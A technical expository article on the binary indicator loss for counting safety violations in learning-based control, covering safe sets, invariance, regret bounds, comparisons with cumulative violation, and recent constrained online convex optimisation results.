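# The indicator loss for safety violations in learning-based control, and the regret guarantees it permits

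## Safe sets, learning controllers and regret

Learning-based control is the branch of control engineering that deals with systems whose behaviour the designer only partly knows. The controller learns the rest from measurements, often taken while it is already running the system. A drone that has to carry a load of unknown weight needs a controller of this kind. Such a controller will sometimes act on a wrong guess, which can break a physical machine. One way to measure safety is to assign a loss of 1 to every time step at which the system is outside a permitted region and 0 to every other step. Researchers call this the indicator loss, and its sum over a run is the number of safety violations. Proofs about that number use ideas from control theory and online learning, which have separate vocabularies.

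### The system and its controller

A control problem starts with a *state*, a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. At each time step the controller picks a *control input*, such as a braking force, and the system moves to a new state. A *disturbance* is anything else that pushes on the system, for example wind, a slope, or an error in the designer's model. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, put all of this into one equation, here with t for the time step:

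x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x is the state, u the input, w the disturbance, and f the *dynamics*, the rule for how the state changes. A *policy* is the controller's rule for turning observations into the next input. The system and the policy together form the *closed loop*, in which the state determines the input and the input helps determine the next state. Safety depends on the whole closed loop, because the same braking policy can be harmless on a light car and dangerous on a heavy one.

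A designer who knows f can do the difficult design work before the machine is switched on. Learning is useful because f is often partly or entirely unknown. In much of the work that Schoellig and colleagues review, the learning is *offline*, using data that engineers collect before the controller starts operating. *Online* learning updates the model or the policy during operation, so the controller has to act while f is still uncertain.

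Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, state the online problem in a form that suits counting violations. The true dynamics are unknown, but the designer has a set of candidate models, possibly very large, that is known to contain them. Such a set is often available because physics supplies the form of the equations, leaving only a handful of parameters, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, unknown within known ranges. The controller maps the whole history of states to the next input, and its guarantee must hold whichever candidate is true.

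### Safe set, margin and severity

The *safe set* S contains the states the system is allowed to be in. A *safety function* g assigns each state a number, which is at most 0 inside the safe set and above 0 outside it. For example, if a car must not pass a stop line at 100 metres, g is the car's position in metres minus 100. The *margin* is −g, so a car at 97 metres has a margin of 3 and a car at 102 metres has a margin of −2. The *severity* is g where g is above 0, and 0 elsewhere, so the first car has a severity of 0 and the second has a severity of 2. A *violation* is a time step at which the state is outside S. If a system has several constraints, each with its own function, g for the whole safe set can be the largest of those functions' values at each state.

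The literature uses both sign conventions. Schoellig and colleagues write their constraints as g ≤ 0, but for barrier functions, a popular tool for certifying safety, they define the safe states as those with b ≥ 0, so a barrier function behaves like a margin. They also describe "soft" constraints, in which the designer lets g exceed 0 by some slack and penalizes the slack. The smallest slack that satisfies the relaxed constraint is the severity.

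### Safe now, doomed later

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second each second. It needs at least 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres short of the line, it is inside the safe set with a margin of 10 metres, but it will overshoot the line by at least 15 metres whatever the controller does. The indicator loss stays at 0 until the car crosses the line.

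A controller therefore needs a set it can stay in, since being in the safe set at the present step is not enough. A set is *forward invariant* under a given policy if every run that starts in the set never leaves it. A set is *control invariant* if, at each of its states, some permitted input keeps the next state in the set. The requirement is stricter with disturbances. For linear systems, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires that for every state in the set there is an input that keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance within the bound. The same input must work for all of these disturbances because the controller chooses it before the disturbance arrives.

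The *viability kernel* is the largest set inside S in which a controller can keep the system indefinitely. For the car before the line, ignoring disturbances and the rounding of time into steps, it consists of the states in which the distance to the line is at least the squared speed divided by 16. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to keep a learning system inside a finite-horizon version of this kernel because some safe states lead inevitably to failure. One general method computes the kernel on a grid over the state space, but Schoellig and colleagues point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Engineers often settle for a smaller invariant set with a known control law, as *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) does for controlling the orientation of a rotating body.

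Here the safe set S is the set of permitted states, whether or not the system can stay in it. Many papers use the term only for an invariant set.

A learning controller faces a further difficulty because the kernel depends on f. If the road is wet and braking slows the car by only 4 metres per second each second, the same car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 25. A controller that does not yet know how well its brakes work cannot tell which states make a safety violation unavoidable.

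### Learning as a repeated game

Online learning, the second field, studies sequences of decisions in which the learner gets feedback after each one. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces it with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the adversary reveals it. The player's *loss* is the squared difference between the guess and the number.

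The total loss on its own is a poor measure of skill, since any player will pay a lot if the numbers jump about. So the theory compares the player with a *comparator*, for instance the best single guess in hindsight, which in this game is the average of all the numbers. The difference is the *regret*:

regret after T rounds = learner's total loss − comparator's total loss

Regret is the difference between two sums. According to Orabona, the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced the idea in 1951, disliked the word "regret" because it seemed to him "charged with emotion".

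Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than T. The average gap per round then tends to 0 or below, so in the long run the learner does at least as well as the comparator. In the guessing game, a player can achieve this by guessing the average of the numbers seen so far. The regret is then at most 4 + 4 ln T, which is about 32 after a thousand rounds and 59 after a million. This bound holds whatever the adversary does, even if future numbers don't resemble past ones. The proof uses the fact that a running average over t rounds can move by only about 1/t in the next round, so the player's guess is never far behind the best one.

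Regret guarantees require some restriction on the losses. Hazan (2019) explains in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* that if losses were unbounded, an adversary could keep shrinking their scale, and the learner would never recover from its first mistake. The indicator loss is always 0 or 1, so it is already bounded.

A regret bound can show that the average number of violations per step tends to 0, but the violations may still continue forever. This happens, for example, if a controller violates safety at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which gives a thousand violations in the first million steps. For this reason, Ho and colleagues require the total number of violations to be finite. Regret also measures safety only relative to the comparator. If the comparator is outside the safe set at every step, a learner that is also outside at every step has zero regret.

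### Regret when decisions change the state

In control, unlike in the guessing game, each action affects how hard the next step is. A car that brakes late, for example, arrives at the next step going too fast. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (Hazan, Kakade and Singh, 2019) therefore evaluates the comparator on the states it would have visited if it had been in control from the start, under the same disturbances. If the comparator were evaluated from the learner's states instead, it would inherit the effects of the learner's earlier mistakes, and a policy that would have avoided those mistakes would get no credit for doing so.

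Under this definition, they prove regret that grows like T to the power 2/3 for linear systems with unknown dynamics, measured against the best linear controller chosen with complete foreknowledge. The theorem requires that the learner start with a controller that already keeps the system stable and that the costs be convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The indicator loss is not convex, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the safe set, so the result does not directly apply to violation counts.

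The significance of a regret bound depends on the comparator, which the theorist chooses. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (2025) uses a fairly weak comparator, the best constant input, and contrasts it with the strongest possible one, a clairvoyant controller that knows all future disturbances and costs.

### Disturbances and feedback

An *adversarial* disturbance may be any sequence within a stated bound, and a guarantee must hold for the worst such sequence. This model assumes nothing else about the disturbance, so it also covers modelling errors, which need not behave like noise. A *random* disturbance comes from a probability distribution, usually with independent draws, and the guarantees then concern expected values or probabilities. An adversarial guarantee also covers random disturbances that stay within the bound, but not Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

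How a controller can learn depends on whether the noise is random or adversarial. When the noise is independent and averages out to zero, the standard method is to fit a model by least squares and let the errors cancel. Hazan and colleagues warn that least squares can settle on the wrong model when an adversary chooses the noise, and they use a different estimator that relies on random inputs injected by the controller.

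Regret also depends on how much the learner observes after each decision. *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (2014) defines *full feedback* as the setting where the learner observes its own loss and the loss of every other choice it could have made. Under *bandit feedback* it observes only its own loss. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a learner that has to pick one of ten labels. If it is told the correct label, it knows how all ten choices would have fared, but if it is told only that its choice was wrong, it can rule out just that label. According to *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2023), regret under bandit feedback grows with the square root of the number of options, which is significantly worse than under full feedback.

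In control, knowing the dynamics can turn feedback on the policy that was run into feedback on every other policy. A controller that knows a linear system exactly can subtract the predicted next state from the observed one to recover the disturbance. It can then simulate any other policy under the same disturbances and compute what that policy would have cost. Without the dynamics, it has data only from the run that took place.

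### A one-dimensional example

The smallest system that shows the whole problem has a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with x(0) = 0

The constant a is unknown but lies in [−Δ, Δ]. The disturbance w(t) is adversarial, with size at most 1, and the input u(t) has no limit. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) studies how far from 0 an adversary can push the state of this system. Counting violations also requires a safe set, which here is |x| ≤ 1 + ε for a small ε > 0, so g(x) = |x| − 1 − ε and the margin is 1 + ε − |x|.

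A controller that knows a can play u(t) = −a·x(t), which cancels the first two terms and leaves x(t+1) = w(t). The state then never exceeds 1 in size, so the margin never drops below ε and the violation count stays at 0. No controller can guarantee a bound smaller than 1, because the disturbance can push in the direction of a·x(t) + u(t) after the controller has chosen u(t). Even with full knowledge of a, safety therefore can't be guaranteed in a set narrower than |x| ≤ 1, and ε is the extra room the safe set allows beyond that minimum.

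A controller that does not know a might try a fixed rule u(t) = −k·x(t). The state then follows x(t+1) = (a − k)·x(t) + w(t), which stays bounded only if a − k is smaller than 1 in size. As Ho notes, one k can achieve this for every a in the range only when Δ is below 1. With Δ = 3, k = 0, a true value of a = 3 and a disturbance of 1 at every step, the state runs through 1, 4, 13, 40 and keeps growing. So when Δ = 3, no fixed rule of this kind provides the stabilising controller that Hazan and colleagues assume at the outset, and the controller has to learn. Even for smaller Δ, a bounded state can be unsafe. With Δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and k = 0, the state can rise towards 2 and be outside the safe set at every step from the second onwards.

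The natural comparator is the controller that is given a. Its violation count is 0, so a learner's regret in violations equals the learner's violation count. A clairvoyant comparator that is also given the disturbances could hold the state at exactly 0, but its indicator loss would also be 0, so it would do no better.

How much the learner can find out about a in one step depends on the state. After each step it knows x(t), u(t), x(t+1) and that w(t) is at most 1 in absolute value, which confines a to an interval of width 2/|x(t)|. The interval has width 4 at x = 0.5 and width 0.2 at x = 10, while at x = 0 the learner gains no information about a. The learner therefore gets its most precise information when the state is far from 0 and outside the safe set.

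## What the indicator loss measures and why it is chosen

The indicator loss at step t depends only on which side of the boundary the state is on:

ℓ(t) = 1 if g(x(t)) > 0, and ℓ(t) = 0 if g(x(t)) ≤ 0

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated robot tasks for testing learning algorithms, uses this form for its speed limits. The cost is 1 when the robot exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, so g is the speed minus the limit. Ho and colleagues use a slightly more general version, in which the binary cost may also depend on the control input and change from step to step. This covers, for example, limits on braking force or a no-fly zone that applies only at certain times.

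The sum of ℓ(t) over a run is the violation count, which is 0 exactly when the system never leaves the safe set. If the state is random, the expected loss at step t is the probability that the system is outside the safe set at that step. By linearity of expectation, the expected count is the sum of these probabilities, even if violations at different steps are correlated. A controller with a 1% chance of being outside at each step therefore has an expected count of 10 over a thousand steps. This could mean about ten violations in every run, or 99 perfect runs in a hundred and one run that spends all thousand steps outside.

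As in the one-dimensional example, regret equals the learner's violation count when the comparator never violates safety. Any other comparator has a positive count, which makes the regret smaller than the learner's count. A bound on the learner's count therefore also bounds the regret against every comparator.

### The case for a binary loss

Many safety requirements are limits that a system must not cross. *Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies an electricity network whose operator must keep the voltage at every bus (a connection point in the network) within fixed limits, since voltages outside them can damage equipment and cause outages. The paper's safety guarantee is about violations of these limits, while a separate cost covers how far the voltages are from their nominal values and how abruptly the controller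 changes its inputs.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue more generally, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which the system doesn't become meaningfully safer. If a car has plenty of room to brake, it is no safer 60 metres from a stop line than 50 metres from it. This is a good reason for the loss to be flat inside the safe set, but not for it to be flat outside. A car 1 metre past the line and a car 20 metres past it, in the middle of the junction, have both broken the rule, but most people would not call them equally unsafe.

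With the indicator loss, the designer also does not have to guess how heavily to penalise a disaster. That guess is hard to avoid in ordinary *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. To get safety from a single reward, the designer has to subtract a penalty for each violation. Ray and colleagues point out that the designer cannot work out the right penalty before running the algorithm. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

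*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) measured how hard it is to guess penalty weights that work. A simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. The experiment tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, many of the seven weights worked. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and was good at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

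The penalties in that experiment were indicator losses multiplied by weights, so making the loss binary isn't enough to solve the problem. Keeping violations out of the reward and putting a limit on them instead helps. Roy and colleagues divide the expected sum of the indicator by its largest possible value, which turns the limit into a rate between 0 and 1 that a designer can choose directly. When a cost has an arbitrary scale, choosing the limit can take an experiment. They cite an earlier project whose researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to see what values the cost typically took. With the indicator, the designer still has to decide whether a violation rate of 1% is tolerable, but the number has a plain meaning.

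The indicator loss is at most 1 per step, so the violation count over T steps is at most T. This bound helps with regret guarantees. Total severity has no such bound if the state keeps growing.

Another advantage of the indicator loss is that it does not depend on the units or scaling of the safety function. If two safety functions g and h have the same safe set, then g is above 0 exactly when h is, so they give the same indicator loss at every state. For the car, it makes no difference whether g is the distance past the line in metres, in feet, or cubed. This is more useful when a system has several constraints, such as limits on temperature and voltage. Using the indicator of leaving the joint safe set avoids having to decide how many volts count as much as one degree, which a total severity would require.

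Comparisons between tasks have the same difficulty. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the scale of the costs varies across its Safety Gymnasium tasks. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared algorithms on six tasks, from a running four-legged robot to simulated driving, and used a binary cost for every task. They considered richer costs, such as a car's distance from the edge of the road, but these must be designed by hand for each task, which is sometimes intractable. The binary cost let them use the same safety threshold for all six.

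However, the violation count can depend heavily on where the boundary is set. In the one-dimensional example, take the controller that knows a and cancels the dynamics, and let the disturbance be 1 at every step. The state is then 1 at every step after the start. If the safe set is |x| ≤ 1.1, the violation count stays at 0. If it is |x| ≤ 0.9, every step after the start is a violation, although the state is only 0.1 outside the set. An engineer who knows the boundary only to within 0.1 therefore cannot tell whether this controller will never violate the constraint or violate it at every step after the start.

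Different kinds of requirements fit the same format, and Ho and colleagues list tracking, safety and stability. For tracking, the loss is 1 whenever the system is further from its intended path than some tolerance. For stability, the engineer can pick a radius r and set the loss to 1 whenever |x| > r. A finite violation count then means that the state eventually comes within r of the origin and stays there. If the count is finite for every positive r, the state converges to 0 in the usual mathematical sense. A finite count for a single radius is weaker, since the state could keep moving inside that radius forever.

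Ho and colleagues also show that if one control design is robust for several requirements, each requirement gets its own bound on violations. This is safer than adding all the violations together, which would count a slightly late turn the same as a collision.

### The price of a binary loss

The loss is flat on both sides of the safe set's boundary and jumps at the boundary, so its slope is 0 wherever it has one. Many learning algorithms improve a controller by following the slope of the loss, but a small change to the controller usually leaves this loss unchanged. The slope therefore doesn't show how to improve the controller, even when it misses the safe set by a wide margin.

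Randomness can make the expected loss continuous even though the loss itself is binary. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a binary failure cost and points out that its expected value is a continuous function of the policy. In the one-dimensional system, suppose the controller brings the state to m before the disturbance arrives, and the disturbance is uniformly random between −1 and 1. With the safe set |x| ≤ 1 + ε, the probability of a violation is 0 while m is between 0 and ε, then rises as (m − ε)/2 until it reaches 1. A learner can use this slope of one half to adjust the controller and make violations less likely.

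Under an adversarial disturbance, the worst-case loss is 0 if |m| ≤ ε and 1 otherwise, so the jump moves inwards but is not smoothed. Algorithms that need a slope in this setting have to use a substitute, such as the severity.

The loss also stays at 0 for a car that can no longer stop before the line, so the learner gets no warning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent has to fail a few times if it learns purely online and the binary signal is its only information about safety. Even so, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that a learner with only a binary damage signal can identify every unsafe action in finite expected time, so its exposure to damage does not go on indefinitely.

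In the setting of Ho and colleagues, the indicator loss is used to score the controller but is not its only source of information. The controller observes the full state at every step and has the specification in advance, so it can compute its margin and brake early, even though the score only counts violations. The loss gives no warning before a violation, which is a serious problem for an agent that receives only zeros and ones, but much less of one for a controller that can compute its distance from the boundary.

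An agent can also get a warning by predicting the indicator loss further ahead. Zhang and colleagues require the expected discounted sum of future losses to be at most 0.1 at every state the agent visits. Discounting multiplies a loss k steps ahead by γ to the power k, for some γ below 1. If γ is 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen 100 steps from now contributes about 0.37, which breaks the limit, and one 229 steps away still contributes just over 0.1. For the car that can no longer stop, this sum is large well before the car reaches the line. But the prediction must be reliable, and an agent without a model has to learn it from violations it has already had.

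The indicator loss also gives a graze and a crash the same score. For example, in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2021), a simulated four-legged robot runs through a maze and receives a cost of 1 for every step at which its torso is within 1.8 units of a wall. It also receives a cost of 1 if it topples over, which ends the run. A robot that walks too close to a wall for 50 steps therefore has a total cost of 50, while one that topples over straight away has a total cost of 1.

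Falling over is the better policy if only the number of violations matters. Roy and colleagues warn that penalties can give an agent this kind of incentive to end an episode as soon as possible. The maze task also gives the robot a constant reward for surviving, which discourages falling, but that reward is not part of the safety cost.

Recent work uses both binary costs and costs that grow with the size of the violation. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) has a binary cost for speeding, for touching the ground with a restricted limb and for leaving the permitted region. Its cost for rising above a height limit grows with the excess, and some of its hazard costs grow with how deep the robot goes into the hazard. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) sums the excess at each step and doesn't let a low cost at one step offset a high cost at another. Ho considers only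 the largest size the state reaches, so a long stretch of good behaviour cannot offset one bad step.

### Zero violations by doing nothing

A car that never leaves its parking space never crosses the stop line, so its violation count is 0, but it is useless. Any system with a safe resting state can likewise avoid violations by staying there, so the violation count needs to be paired with another criterion.

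The violation count is usually combined with a task objective. Ray and colleagues keep reward and safety cost separate and seek the highest expected reward among policies whose expected total cost is below a limit. They averaged results over 18 simulated environments and scaled them so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the safety cost, scores 1 on each measure. A version of PPO that adjusts a penalty for violations during training had a cost rate of 0.245 and a task reward of 0.24. It cut violations by about three quarters but also lost about three quarters of the task performance, and the violation count alone would not show that loss.

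Another approach is to make the task itself a binary requirement, which the format of Ho and colleagues allows. If the loss is also 1 at every step after some deadline until the car arrives, a car that stays parked adds a violation at every step after the deadline. A theorist can also restrict the set of controllers, for instance to those that follow a given path, which rules out staying parked.

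In some systems, however, such as the one-dimensional example with a = 3, doing nothing lets the state grow without limit. Keeping the violation count low is then difficult in itself, so a bound on that count is a substantial guarantee even without a task objective.

### How conventions change the count

Two researchers can agree on the safe set and still report very different violation totals for the same runs. Suppose the safe set requires a robot to be inside a permitted zone and within a speed limit. The robot makes ten one-minute runs, or *episodes*. In one of them it leaves the zone twice, once for 1 second and once for half a second. It breaks the speed limit throughout the longer excursion and at no other time.

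| Measure | At 10 steps per second | At 100 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Steps outside the safe set | 15 | 150 |
| Violations of each constraint, added together | 25 | 250 |
| Exits from the safe set | 2 | 2 |
| Episodes with at least one violation | 1 | 1 |
| Violation rate | 0.25% | 0.25% |

*Cautious Bayesian MPC* (2020) counts unsafe episodes rather than unsafe steps, where an episode is unsafe if the expected state is outside the permitted set at any step. It shows that each unsafe episode adds at least a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so the regret divided by that amount is an upper bound on the number of unsafe episodes. An episode counts once whether the violation lasts one step or many. If every episode has at most L steps, the number of steps in violation can be up to L times the number of episodes with a violation. The two counts agree if an episode ends at the first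 failure, as it does for Bharadhwaj and colleagues, and the expected count for one episode is then the probability of failure.

The indicator loss counts the steps a system spends outside the safe set, rather than its exits from that set. An exit happens when the state is outside now and was inside one step earlier. A system that leaves once and never returns has one exit but an unlimited violation count, so a bound on exits does not limit the time spent outside. A bound on violations does limit the number of exits, because every exit involves at least one violating step. Descriptions of experiments can be ambiguous about which is counted. *Safe CoR* (2024) counts a violation "when the agent enters hazard zones or collides with obstacles", which could mean each entry or each step inside.

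**Joint or separate constraints.** Safety Gym, a benchmark by Ray and colleagues, reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object. It also reports a combined cost, which can be either the sum or a flag that is 1 if any cost is nonzero. Ray and colleagues use the flag in their experiments. With m constraints, the sum is between one and m times the flag. The gap can be wide in a power network, where one disturbance may push dozens of buses outside their limits in the same step. Adding up the bounds on each constraint's violation count gives a bound on the joint count.

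**Sampling rate.** A one-second excursion counts as 10 violations at 10 Hz and 100 at 100 Hz. Multiplying the count by the step length gives the approximate time in violation, which is easier to compare across sampling rates. A guarantee of at most 50 violations allows 5 seconds at 10 Hz and half a second at 100 Hz. But the bound has to be derived again when the rate changes, because shorter steps change the dynamics and disturbance per step. Slow sampling can also miss violations. At 10 Hz, an excursion of a twentieth of a second falls between two samples about half the time.

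A learning controller's violation rate can depend heavily on whether the count includes the learning period. Zhang and colleagues report both versions. On a task where a cart has to balance a pole, one method that switches to a recovery policy when it predicts danger had violations at 0.10% of steps by the end of training, but at 16.63% of steps over the whole of training. A physical cart would have gone through all of those violations, so the second figure is the relevant one for a controller that learns while it runs.

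Ray and colleagues chose to measure safety regret by the rate of violations over the whole of training rather than the raw count, partly because the rate makes runs of unequal length comparable. They call the choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial". Bad behaviour early in training can have little effect on the rate if the run is much longer, and a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe phases can have the same rate as a steady one. With the raw count, early violations still count in full however long the run continues.

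## Counting violations and measuring their size

The violation count does not measure how far outside the safe set the system goes. Two other totals use the values of the safety function g. The *net sum* adds g over all steps, so a step with a positive margin lowers the total. The *cumulative violation* adds the severities, which are never negative, so no step can lower it. Most of the theory of online learning with constraints is about these two totals, and its guarantees apply to the violation count only under extra conditions.

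### Three totals for the same run

For a run of T steps, the totals are:

net sum = Σ g(x(t))

cumulative violation = Σ max(g(x(t)), 0)

violation count = Σ ℓ(t)

They can disagree completely, as three runs with T = 10,000 show.

| Run | Net sum | Cumulative violation | Violation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| g alternates between +1 and −1 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| g is 0.01 at every step | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
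| g is 100 at one step and 0 at all others | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The alternating run has a net sum of 0, even though the system is outside the safe set half the time. If g were −1 wherever it is 0 in the last run, the net sum would fall to −9,899 and the other two totals would stay the same.

Early work on online learning with constraints measured violations by their net sum. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, objected that steps well inside the limit can cancel violations elsewhere. Ferreira, Xavier and Soares (2026), in *CLASP*, add that the sum can be negative even when many rounds violate the constraint. Cancelling makes sense for a budget, such as a limit on a data centre's average power use, where the centre can go over the limit for an hour and make up for it in the next. Methods that hold the violation rate at a target rely on the same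 kind of offset. Cancelling does not make sense when each violation is dangerous in itself, as when a car crosses a stop line, because stopping well short of the line on another day does not make up for it.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when a constraint limits the expected cost of a whole episode. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) points out that small costs at other steps can then offset a very large cost at one step.

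Yuan and Lamperski proposed adding up the squared severities. Squaring also prevents cancelling and penalises large violations heavily. For the runs in the table, the sums of squares are 5,000, 1 and 10,000. The run that is always slightly outside now looks almost perfect, although it has the highest violation count.

If no severity exceeds G, the squared total is at most G times the cumulative violation. This is why *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) calls the cumulative violation the stricter measure for bounded constraints. The reverse bound is weaker, since the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality only limits the cumulative violation to √(T × squared total). For losses with enough curvature, Ferreira and colleagues prove that the squared total grows only like log T, so the cumulative violation is at most of order √(T log T), or about 300 at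 T = 10,000 ignoring constants.

### Converting between size and count

Suppose every violation has a severity of at least ε. Each one then adds at least ε to the cumulative violation, so:

violation count ≤ cumulative violation / ε

If g never exceeds G, each violation adds at most G, so:

cumulative violation ≤ G × violation count

For example, if the cumulative violation is 100 and all severities are between 0.5 and 10, the system had between 10 and 200 violations.

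The smallest severity a violation can have is called the *gap*. A system with finitely many states always has one, because g takes only finitely many values. If the state is continuous, g can usually take arbitrarily small positive values, so there is no gap. A cumulative violation of 100 still means at most 200 steps had a severity of 0.5 or more, but it doesn't limit the number of smaller violations.

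There may also be no upper limit G. In the uncontrolled run of the one-dimensional system with a = 3, the state grows from 1 to 4, 13, 40 and 121. With the safe set |x| ≤ 1.1, this run has only four violations, but their severities add up to 173.6. The peak, the largest size the state reaches, is a separate quantity.

### Tightening the constraint

A designer can get a bound on the count without a natural gap by giving the learner a stricter constraint, g + ε ≤ 0. This asks for a margin of at least ε instead of 0. Whenever the system really leaves the safe set, g is above 0, so g + ε is above ε. Each real violation therefore adds more than ε to the cumulative violation of the tightened constraint:

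violation count ≤ Σ max(g(x(t)) + ε, 0) / ε

If the sum on the right is 100 and ε is 0.5, the system has at most 200 real violations, however small they are.

Bounds on cumulative violation normally assume a comparator that always satisfies the constraint, so after tightening, the comparator must keep a margin of ε at every step. In the one-dimensional example, the controller that knows a has exactly this margin, and any further tightening would leave no comparator.

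Dividing the tightened severity by ε gives a function that researchers call the *hinge*:

hinge = max(0, 1 + g/ε)

The hinge is 0 when the margin is at least ε, reaches 1 at the boundary, and keeps rising outside it. It is never below the indicator loss, so its sum is at least the number of violations. The sum of the severities can be smaller than that number, since a violation of size 0.01 has an indicator loss of 1.

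The hinge is also convex whenever g is a convex function of the learner's decision, so standard online learning methods can minimise it. Its slope gives the learner a signal before a violation happens. With ε = 0.1 in the one-dimensional example, a state of 1.05 has a hinge loss of 0.5 and an indicator loss of 0. However, the hinge is a very loose upper bound on the indicator loss for large violations. At a state of 40, the hinge loss is 390 and the indicator loss is 1.

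The learner's total hinge loss is, by definition, the comparator's total plus the learner's regret in hinge loss. If the comparator always has a margin of at least ε, its total is 0, so the learner's violation count is at most its regret. If the comparator sits exactly on the boundary, its loss is 1 at every step even though it never violates the constraint, and the bound is useless. This kind of margin assumption also makes thresholds learnable when regret is measured in violations.

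### What online convex optimisation guarantees

*Constrained online convex optimisation* is the standard setting for results on cumulative violation. In each round, the learner picks a decision from a convex set. An adversary then reveals a convex loss and a convex safety function g(t), both of which may change from round to round. The basic version has no state.

The learner chooses each decision before it sees that round's constraint, so it can't avoid every violation. The comparator is the best fixed decision that satisfies every round's constraint, and the theory assumes that at least one decision does. Some restriction on the adversary is necessary for the problem to be well posed, as Sinha and Vaze (2025) explain in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*.

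In 2024, the same two researchers had proved regret of order √T and a cumulative violation of about √T, up to a logarithmic factor. If we ignore constants and logarithms, both are around 100 at T = 10,000. No algorithm can improve the order of the worst-case regret, because an adversary can force regret of order √T even without constraints.

Their method also avoids having to guess a penalty weight in advance. The learner keeps track of Q, its cumulative violation so far, and runs an ordinary online learning algorithm on this combined loss:

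combined loss = original loss + Φ′(Q) × severity

Here Φ is an increasing convex function that the theorist chooses, and Φ′ is its slope. The penalty weight therefore rises as violations accumulate. Because Φ is convex, Φ(Q) increases in each round by at most Φ′(Q) times that round's severity. The comparator's severity is always 0, so adding up the rounds gives:

Φ(Q(T)) + regret ≤ Φ(0) + regret in the combined loss

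A regret bound for the combined loss limits both the regret on the original losses and Q(T). If the original losses are between 0 and 1, their regret is at least −T, so a function Φ that grows fast enough forces Q(T) to be small.

The 2025 result lets the designer trade regret for safety. For decisions with d coordinates and a parameter β between 0 and 1, Sinha and Vaze prove the following, up to logarithmic factors:

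regret of order √(dT) + T^β, with cumulative violation of order d × T^(1−β)

Ignoring d and the constants, regret and cumulative violation are both 100 when β = 1/2 and T = 10,000. With β = 3/4, regret rises to 1,000 and cumulative violation falls to 10. This is a sensible trade for a self-driving car, where the regret might be wasted fuel. However, the general algorithm's computation per round grows like T^d, which is impractical for all but the smallest d. Sinha and Vaze give a gradient-based version that needs much less computation but requires the losses and constraints to be smooth.

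### Improvements in 2026

Several newer results use the fact that the set of decisions satisfying every constraint so far can only shrink as constraints arrive. One simple algorithm takes a gradient step to reduce the loss and then moves to the nearest point of this set. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) proved in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* that in two dimensions the algorithm's cumulative violation is at most of order T^(1/3), which is about 22 at T = 10,000, while its regret remains of order √T. According to the paper, researchers widely believed that this combination was impossible.

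The proof uses the fact that cuts can remove only a limited total area and perimeter from a set in the plane. Suppose a new constraint forces the learner to move a distance p, and the old set has width w along the line of the cut. The cut removes an area of at least pw/2. If w is much larger than p, it also shortens the perimeter by at least about p²/w. After T such cuts of equal size, the lost area times the lost perimeter is at least about T²p³/2. This product can't exceed a constant, so p is at most of order T^(−2/3) and the total distance Tp is at most of order T^(1/3).

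The three researchers conjectured that the true total is constant in two dimensions, but later disproved this in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026). The paper constructs a sequence of losses and constraints on which the algorithm's cumulative violation is of order T^((d−1)/(2d)). For d = 2 this is T^(1/4), which leaves a gap between the lower bound and T^(1/3). The lower bound applies only to this algorithm, so another one might do better.

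In *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets*, Sarkar and Chakrabartty (2026) prove that regret and cumulative violation both grow at most like √T in any dimension, with no logarithmic factor. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola, both grow at most like log T. They credit an earlier 2026 paper by Sarkar and Sinha with the same dependence on T, and improve the dependence on the dimension.

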